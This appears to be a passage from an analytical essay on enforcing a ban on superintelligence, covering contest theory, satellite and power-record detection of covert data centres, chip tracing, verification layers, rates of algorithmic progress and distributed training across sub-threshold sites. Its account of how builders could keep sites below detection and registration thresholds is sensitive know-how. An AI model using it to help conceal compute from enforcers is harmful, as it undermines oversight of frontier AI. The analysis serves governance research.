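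Deck and Sheremeta (2012), in *Fight or Flight?*, studied a "game of siege", a sequence of battles in which the side that spends more wins each one. The attacker needs only one victory, so the defender must win every battle. In theory, the defender fights only if its prize is more than n − 1 times the attacker's prize, where n is the number of battles. Otherwise it gives up at the start. If the siege has no end, the defender always gives up at the start, because winning a battle puts it back where it was, minus what it spent fighting.

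Deck and Sheremeta tried this with 96 students at Chapman University. The attacker's prize was always 50. With three battles and a defender's prize of 150, defenders should in theory have won 31 per cent of the contests, but they won 41 per cent. In two harder settings, one with four battles and the other with a defender's prize of only 100, they should have surrendered immediately. They spent nothing in fewer than 5 per cent of the battles where they should have surrendered, and so won 27 and 29 per cent of those contests.

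The defenders' persistence lost them between 7 and 17 tokens per contest on average. People evidently defend things for longer than profit would justify, which weakens any prediction that governments will abandon a ban just because it looks unprofitable. Defenders were also more likely to win later battles than the first. Many attackers concentrated their effort in one big attack. In nearly half of the contests that lasted at least three battles, the largest attack was at least ten times the size of the next largest.

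### Which assumptions fit AI

A ban on superintelligence would benefit people every year it held, since they would be alive and in control that year. This gives its defenders a reason to keep fighting even without a final victory. The game of siege makes an endless ban look hopeless only because its defender receives nothing until the siege is over. That all-or-nothing prize fits only someone who thinks a delay has no value. The game also assumes that one breakthrough ends it, which is true of a system that nobody could contain, but not of an ordinary successor.

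All these games have a single attacker, whereas many builders could try to make a stronger AI. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) apply the same structure to groups, with several terrorist organisations attacking a country and several intelligence agencies defending it. Attackers who share a goal can leave the work to whichever of them is best placed. AI builders mostly want a stronger AI for themselves, so one builder's attempt may prompt others to try too, instead of making their attempts unnecessary. Even if each builder concentrates on a single route, enforcers might have to defend many routes at once.

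A ban's defender isn't a single player either. Each member of a coalition does the work of policing its own territory but shares the benefit with everyone, so some members may do too little. Unlike the games, a real ban could imprison people who try and fail, which would reduce what a builder expects to gain from an attempt. In the auction experiment, attackers won 68 per cent of rounds when their prize was 80 and 33 per cent when it was 40.

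Kovenock and colleagues point out that, in theory, halving the attacker's costs has the same effect as doubling its prize. Algorithmic progress lowers a builder's costs, and the estimate behind the MIRI draft treaty is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If compute were a builder's only expense, that would be equivalent to tripling its prize every year. A defender whose prize is 20 times the attacker's never surrenders with 21 fronts or fewer. A year later that limit would be 7 fronts, and a year after that, 3. Salaries, buildings and secrecy also cost money and don't get cheaper at that rate, so the limit would really fall more slowly. The trend would still favour builders unless enforcers also slowed research or found cheaper ways to monitor.

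For AI, the most important assumption is that attempts succeed or fail independently, and it fits some routes much better than others. Builders who need advanced chips depend on the same suppliers, so their attempts could all fail together. In Clark and Konrad's model, merging 100 fronts into one raises the defender's success rate from about 7 per cent to 95 per cent when the defender's prize is 20 times the attacker's. Researchers looking for a method that works on ordinary computers share no such supplier. Their chances still depend on whether such a method exists, but if it does, each additional group searching makes a discovery more likely.

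## Whether a hidden project would be found

Whether enforcers would find a covert project depends mainly on its size. A data centre as large as those that train frontier models in 2026 is very hard to hide, but one with a hundred chips looks much like any other small commercial site. Open research gives only rough answers for sizes in between. As algorithms improve, a builder can get the same result from a smaller site, which is harder to find.

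### Why finding hidden chips is the hardest task

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that enforcers must control any computing power sufficient to break an agreement. They divide this work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing banned work, making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that their owners haven't declared. For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which the available methods stop working.

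They find no particular size at which monitoring known chips or tracking new ones becomes impossible, though both get more expensive as more actors become able to violate the agreement. Inspectors watch each chip individually, so a lower threshold doesn't make any one chip harder to watch. If inspectors can't tell what a building's chips are doing, they can cut its power. Tracking new chips remains feasible because so few factories make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

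Enforcers don't know where hidden chips are, or whether any exist. As the threshold falls, the sites that matter look more like ordinary buildings, and enforcers have more buildings to check. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first. They compared eight detailed proposals for agreements or ways to verify them, and found that the proposals mostly cover chips already being monitored.

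If the tracking of new chips works, enforcers need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards. But better algorithms would still let those chips do more each year.

### What a site looks like from outside

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and much of the equipment that removes it stands outdoors. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI uses this equipment to map large data centres. Its researchers count and measure the fans in satellite images to estimate how much power a site uses, though the true cooling capacity can be twice or half their estimate. They then work out how much computing that power could support. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has 237 MW of power for its computers and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s.

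According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, satellite images with 50-centimetre pixels can show the main halls, electrical substations and rows of backup generators at sites of this size. A series of images also shows construction progressing over months. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images contradicted some of what companies had announced. The images can't show the chips inside, and the study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings and have no clearly distinctive features.

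Koopmanschap and Barten describe how smaller sites have weaker signatures. The last column of the table shows how long each site, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, would take to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, the rough estimate for a frontier model in 2026.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical equipment outside | How it compares with other buildings | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
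|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant, often a substation and generators | Stands out clearly | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Unusual for a building of its size | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Resembles a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings | 790 years |

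A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has cooling towers typical of a much larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of those at or below that size. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and does not stand out in this way.

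Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Most commercial buildings use much more power at some hours than at others, while a data centre draws a steady load day and night. An electricity company can see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The United States alone has millions of businesses whose loads could hide a steady 0.1 MW. Electricity records can therefore shorten a list of suspects but can't show that a building contains AI chips.

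The MIRI draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the site needed to reach that capability in a given time shrinks about tenfold every two years. A project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four, when anyone searching by satellite would have to distinguish the site from hospitals and supermarkets.

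More efficient chips make a hidden project harder to find, because satellites detect signs of power use and heat rather than computation. At the Omaha site's current ratio of computing to power, 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or about 23,000 per 10 MW.

### How reliable the 10 MW limit is

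The claim that satellites reveal most data centres above 10 MW comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies sites from satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence of the true detection rate. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample contained no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the ability to recognise them could disappear anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't state how many large sites the test included. If there were 20, a program that recognised 90 per cent of such sites would have a 12 per cent chance of a perfect score.

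Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than finding one in a country. If enforcers scanned a million buildings with a program that wrongly flags one ordinary building in every thousand, they would have to investigate about a thousand false alarms, even if only one of the buildings were a real site. Epoch AI narrows its search by starting from news, satellite imagery and earlier research, according to its *Methodology*. Its researchers acknowledge that they may never hear of some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. The 10 MW figure is best understood as the size at which someone already looking at a data centre can probably recognise it.

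Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal sites smaller than the figure, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that open research doesn't describe. But the figure is for a builder who doesn't try to hide. If the builder does try, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say that researchers have barely investigated deliberate concealment and that its effects are very uncertain.

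This uncertainty matters because a site near the top of that range could match a 2026 frontier training run within a year. Open research doesn't show how likely enforcers would be to miss such a site.

### What chip accounts add

Enforcers can also trace where the chips went. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers have traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. They attribute about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

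They treat this remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound isn't very reassuring, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. But a single builder would have to gather all the missing chips to reach it, and some are probably held by small companies with nothing to hide.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has mapped sites that contain roughly 3 million chips, only about 15 per cent of the total. The project has looked only for large sites, so the other 85 per cent aren't necessarily hidden. Under an agreement, enforcers could ask a known owner to show them its chips, but they would have nobody to ask about chips that haven't been traced to an owner. It can be unclear who is using even a mapped site, because AI companies rent much of their computing power and sometimes keep the arrangements secret.

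Scher and colleagues propose looking for chips that have already disappeared by monitoring the black market and running sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. These methods could expose a builder who is still gathering chips, but they do little to expose one who already has enough and has stopped trading.

### How different kinds of evidence combine

A site that one method misses could still be found by another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. The three technical layers use security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three depend mostly on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews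 with staff, and national intelligence work. This RAND working paper has not had formal peer review, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around satellite images, public information and inspections of suspected sites, so they treat them as supplements to these layers. This is consistent with what Koopmanschap and Barten found about large sites, because a method that finds most unconcealed data centres may still be unreliable when an owner is trying to hide one.

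The technical layers would work mostly by preventing hidden sites. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory until it is destroyed, or manufacturers could build chips and servers that stop working without regular permission. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest technical methods need years of development and that existing chips are a problem. Finding chips already hidden when a ban begins would therefore depend mainly on people and intelligence agencies.

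A verification system is only about as good as its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues point out, because a cheating builder will choose the task where detection is least likely. Suppose enforcers have three independent methods for checking declared chips, each of which catches 60 per cent of violations, so that together they catch about 94 per cent. If only one 60 per cent method covers hidden sites, a sensible builder will use a hidden site and escape 40 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth method for declared chips would not change that. Enforcers therefore face a weakest-link problem across tasks, since a gap in any one can be exploited, but a best-shot problem within each task, since one method that works is enough.

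Combining detection methods helps less when they depend on the same clue. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but both kinds of picture show only the outside of a building, so one that looks ordinary in satellite images will often look ordinary in aerial ones too. Electricity records can reveal something that neither picture shows. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect more from combining images with electricity records than from using either alone.

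Methods can also fail together because they need help from the same government. Enforcers need the host country's cooperation to read its electricity records, fly over its territory or interview its engineers, but not to use satellites or spies. If the host government is the builder, it can obstruct every method that needs its cooperation. In the example of three methods that each catch 60 per cent, a government that disables two cuts the overall detection rate from 94 per cent to 60.

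But avoiding one method of detection can expose a builder to another. Disguising a large data centre takes extra work and extra contractors, and Baker and colleagues note that each additional person might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably omit many of the people who built, maintained or supplied equipment for the data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that even the technicians who install the cooling may know something useful.

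If 300 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a project, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. But a government can choose staff for their loyalty, tell each as little as possible, and threaten them all with the same punishment, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, though these are among the easiest measures to set up.

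They suggest ways to make reporting safer. Staff from declared companies could regularly visit an office that the verifiers control, and every visit could last the same length of time so that nobody can tell who reported something. Verifiers could also ask staff to check their employer's declarations, since an engineer who knows of no violation may still notice a false figure. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would probably adopt such a ban only if concern about AI were widespread. That seems reasonable for a company in an open society, but it is less convincing for a military project whose staff believe they are protecting their country.

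Many clues will be ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues propose a gradual response that moves from requests for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover what happens after detection, legal obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their results therefore show what enforcers could find under favourable political conditions, and real governments may find less.

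Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to prevent violations at a fixed level of capability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see its role as monitoring the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences. They add that governments could extend that period, at a high cost, by restricting chip production and perhaps some research.

### Why research is harder to see than training

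Restricting research would slow the fall in the compute needed to build a stronger AI, but research leaves fewer traces than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Barnett found that developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. About half took less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s could complete in less than four days at 40 per cent efficiency.

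Such experiments would fall below even the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight such chips in the world. Satellites and electricity records are little help in finding equipment that fits in a server rack.

However, a count of innovations doesn't show how much each one matters. Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations differs between small and large training runs. Industry researchers also report that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in larger ones. A covert group with eight chips could therefore generate plenty of promising ideas without knowing which of them would improve a frontier model. To find out, it would need more chips, which would make the group easier to detect. Nobody has publicly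 established how severely a shortage of computing power limits frontier research, so it is unclear how far such a group could get.

Enforcers could use the need for scale to help find hidden projects. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that were unknown when the ban began. A group that had secretly discovered a method would then risk exposure if it tried to use it on those clusters. This check would cover most of the world's large data centres, but it wouldn't reveal a group that both discovers a method and trains with it on hidden chips.

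Scher lists 28 measures and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so searches may find written records. Some people who oppose the ban might also publish their findings.

A ban would also discourage many researchers from continuing. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the site needed for a given capability would take about 21 years to shrink tenfold, instead of two. Large projects could then stay visible for decades even if enforcers missed many small research groups. Progress might slow less than this, since the people who continued could be the most capable or the best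 funded.

AI systems that can do research would weaken this protection. A project with suitable chips could run many copies of such a system and would need fewer human researchers who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as leaders and building maintenance staff, but accept that relying on informants would become less effective. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems to refuse banned work and report it, although people could remove this behaviour.

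Running a strong model takes far less hardware than training one. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) put the minimum for running one at eight to sixteen GPUs for standard systems and 72 or more for some designs in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. A serious research effort would probably need many times that number to run its agents and test their ideas, but its site could still be much smaller than those that satellites can recognise.

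Automated checks on monitored chips could scan users' requests to AI models and flag banned research. Scher notes that such monitoring might raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching human researchers. But users might disguise their requests, and the checks would give strong assurance only if they covered nearly every chip able to run such models. Automated detection has often disappointed in the related field of computer security. An AI security engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* described years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour on servers and browsers, and said that "we never really succeeded at that".

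Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in enforcing a research ban, because covert groups could use them both to test ideas and to run AIs that do research. Until AI can do most of the research, a covert project needs experts as well as chips, so enforcers can look for either. After that, the project may need only chips, and enforcers would have to rely much more on finding those.

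## How many actors could build a successor

Between five and 30 organisations probably have access to enough chips to train a frontier model in 2026. This number is n in the compounding formula, and it is small enough for governments to monitor each builder. It will stay small only if the compute needed for a given capability falls slowly. Estimates of the rate of decline range from almost zero to sixtyfold a year.

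### Who could do it today

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The table's last column shows how long each would take to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what a frontier model is estimated to need, if it stopped all other work and ran its chips at 40 per cent efficiency.

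| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent interval | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 18 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 24 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 29 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 47 days |

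No company would stop all its other work for one training run. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. But even half of SpaceXAI's chips could finish the run in about three months, so all five companies had enough. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

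OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total sold by then at 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 29 per cent owned by everyone else was about 5.8 million.

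A frontier run needs 290,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, so the remaining 5.8 million could equip at most 20 more owners. Adding the five largest owners and the two developers that mostly rent gives a rough ceiling of 27 organisations. The true number must be lower, since many of the remaining chips belong to small owners. But a builder willing to wait a year would need only about 79,000 chips, so the 5.8 million could equip up to 73 owners.

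Most AI chips are not training frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle therefore have the hardware to attempt a frontier model, though they would have to take chips from paying customers and find people who know how to use them.

Governments could order owners to make their chips available. The United States has authority over all five developers in the table and the five largest chip owners. The Chinese government could draw on the roughly 1.1 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China, and if each is as fast as an H100, about a quarter of them would be enough for a frontier run. Other countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, could seize the machines, but most of these countries would need foreign experts to use them. It is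 safe to count two states as capable, but any higher count depends on guesses about who could hire or keep the right staff.

The supply of skilled people limits the number of builders about as tightly as the supply of chips. If a project needs a core of 300 researchers, the roughly 5,000 that Scher and colleagues count at the leading companies could staff about 17 projects. Former employees, academics and engineers at companies just behind the frontier might raise the total to tens of thousands, but few of them have managed a very large training run. This limit will loosen as AI takes over more of the work.

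### Matching the best model and going past it

An organisation that can match today's best model can't necessarily build a successor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a way to measure how far apart the leading developers are. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − T)).

Here C is the model's capability, T is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 per cent on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty.

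On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten in late 2025, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress. If only the leader had stopped, the others would have passed it within months. For perhaps half a dozen companies, then, going from matching the best model to exceeding it is mostly a matter of a short wait.

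Ho and colleagues also estimated that if training compute were held fixed, better methods would still raise capability by around 0.3 units a year, about half the usual pace, with a possible range of 0.1 to 0.5. A freeze on chip production alone would therefore slow the leading developers but not stop them.

### How fast the requirement falls

For builders far behind the leaders, the main question is how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It begins with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

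L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better methods, the paper lets each weight and each token count for more in later years, then fits the rate of increase to the historical record. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models.

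The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses a different method. Within a family of models that share the same algorithms and data, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the methods are. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, while b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This factor depends heavily on k, which is hard to estimate. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

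MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, measures the fall in compute requirements more directly. For each of several levels on an index of benchmark scores, Scher picked out the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then measured how steeply the requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16-fold per year at the median level, and about 60-fold in an average weighted by his own judgement. Estimates for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, because each was based on only a handful of models. Scher forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

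Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these studies and finds them all shaky. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a model took, and few benchmarks stay useful for long enough to show a trend. The 2024 estimate also assumes that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times the true one. The article's author, who worked on some of the estimates, guesses that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

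If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will need 10²⁴ FLOP after ln(100)/ln(r) years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training stage, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models at the frontier | 6× | 2.6 years |
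| Epoch AI (author's guess) | All training | 10× | 2 years |
| MIRI (median) | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 years |
| MIRI (weighted average) | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 years |

At 40 per cent efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents take about a month to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1,000 take the same time to perform 10²⁴. Data centre counts give a rough idea of how many more builders the lower requirement would allow. By the estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has about 25 times as many data centres above 0.1 MW as above 10 MW. If ownership of AI chips follows the same pattern, a hundredfold fall in the requirement would turn ten capable builders into about 250. The requirement would fall that far in about four years at the slowest rate in the table and about one year at the fastest. Many data centres hold no AI chips or share an owner with others, so this calculation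 illustrates how n might grow but doesn't predict its value.

Some of the newcomers won't be ordinary companies. In September 2026 the nonprofit Open Athena began training an open model on computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 535 billion weights, uses 23 billion of them at each step, and trains on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/400 of the estimate for a frontier run but 2.5 times the threshold above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. Open Athena expected the main stage to finish on 1 December.

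### Why catching up is easier than going first

Estimates of the rates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how soon others can repeat a result with less compute. Forecasts of who might build a successor depend on how soon better methods make new results possible, which probably takes longer.

A follower can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Analysts usually count the compute for the small model and leave out the compute for the large one, so the reduction looks like an improvement in methods. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't give access to a higher one. Followers also know that their goal is achievable,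 and they often know roughly how the leader achieved it.

Benchmarks can make followers look better than they are. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic pointed out that developers may tune later models to the tests and that test questions can leak into training data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also save training compute partly by using more compute each time they run. The critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the high result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The critic then dropped that objection, agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one level of capability.

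A lasting ban would make this distinction more important. Builders could match the best existing models fairly quickly by learning from models already available. Beyond that level, they would have no stronger model to learn from, so the slower rates of three- to sixfold would be a better guide. Applying the 60-fold rate to successors assumes that a covert builder could advance as fast alone as by following a leader.

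Small builders may also gain less from better methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the total gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. If this pattern holds at larger scales, much of the measured progress benefited only developers who could afford bigger runs. Whether it holds is very uncertain, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³.

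Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay specialist firms for the rest. One such firm, Surge AI, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. A covert builder couldn't easily buy data on that scale, but it could generate data with a model it already had.

### Dearer frontiers and cheaper imitations

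Training a frontier model gets more expensive each year, while matching an older model gets cheaper. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that spending on frontier training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year, and that each year a dollar buys chips that do 1.37 times as much work as the year before. If a frontier run costs $1 billion today, one in two years would cost about $12 billion. Matching today's capability would then cost only about $59 million, even if algorithms improved just threefold a year.

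Without a ban, fewer organisations may be able to lead even as more become able to do what the leaders did two years earlier. The growing share of chips held by five companies is consistent with this. But a ban stops the leaders, so a builder who catches up with them needs only one more advance to make a successor. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, n grows every year that the ban lasts.

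The MIRI draft would restrict research to slow this growth. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50 per cent a year under the draft. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability would take about 11 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

But slower progress also makes small, patient projects more worthwhile. When everything improves quickly, there is little point in a very long training run, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. In the formula Rahman uses, the longest sensible run lasts

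T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

years, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and investment. This gives about 4.5 months at current rates and about two years under the draft treaty. A builder with two years to spare needs less than a fifth as many chips as one who has to finish in 4.5 months.

### Training spread over many small sites

Those chips don't all have to be in one building. Ordinary training needs constant exchanges between chips, so training a model like DeepSeek's V3 over a typical internet connection would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*. The newer DiLoCo methods need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for a number of steps, H. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average the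 changes, and continue from the result. If H is 20, they communicate a twentieth as often as in ordinary training.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much a builder could achieve this way while keeping every site below the draft treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The sites have connections of 100 megabits per second, well within reach of a household, and up to two years to train. The simulator first works out how much compute a single data centre would need to do the same training:

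C_local = C_throughput × η.

C_throughput is the total number of operations, and η is the fraction that remains after several losses. Communicating less often wastes between 2 and 10 per cent of the compute, and compressing the messages wastes about 1 per cent. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart, which can leave as little as 15 per cent of the compute's value. If several sites have to share one copy, compressing the signals between them loses more.

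A second correction, χ, accounts for model size. Small sites have little memory, so the builder has to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient. Multiplying C_local by χ gives the compute that a well-designed run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model. The last column of the table shows this figure.

| Target (C_local) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
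|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban in the MIRI draft) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (threshold in the EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4, estimated) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5, estimated) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
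| 10²⁶ (threshold in California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that a builder could cross every existing or proposed training threshold without registering any site, and could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. The results support the claim about thresholds much better than the claim about the frontier. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by about 124 but the equivalent efficient compute by only 3.3. The largest network in the table is equivalent to an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the rough estimate for a frontier model in 2026.

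Rahman thinks the χ correction is too harsh in mild cases, since developers often choose smaller models to save on running costs. On the other hand, the simulator assumes that the builder has tens of trillions of tokens of good data. The biggest uncertainty is scale, because the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion weights, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times more copies.

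At 10²⁵ FLOP, spreading training across multiple sites costs about three times as much as using one data centre. It therefore adds few builders who could train a strong model, but it lets more of those who can do so without a building that satellites could recognise.

### How to make small sites less useful

The cheapest way to reach the middle of Rahman's table is to use chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty older A100 chips count as slightly less than 16 H100-equivalents, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. The extra memory lets a site hold a much larger model. Rahman therefore proposes that owners register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, whatever its speed.

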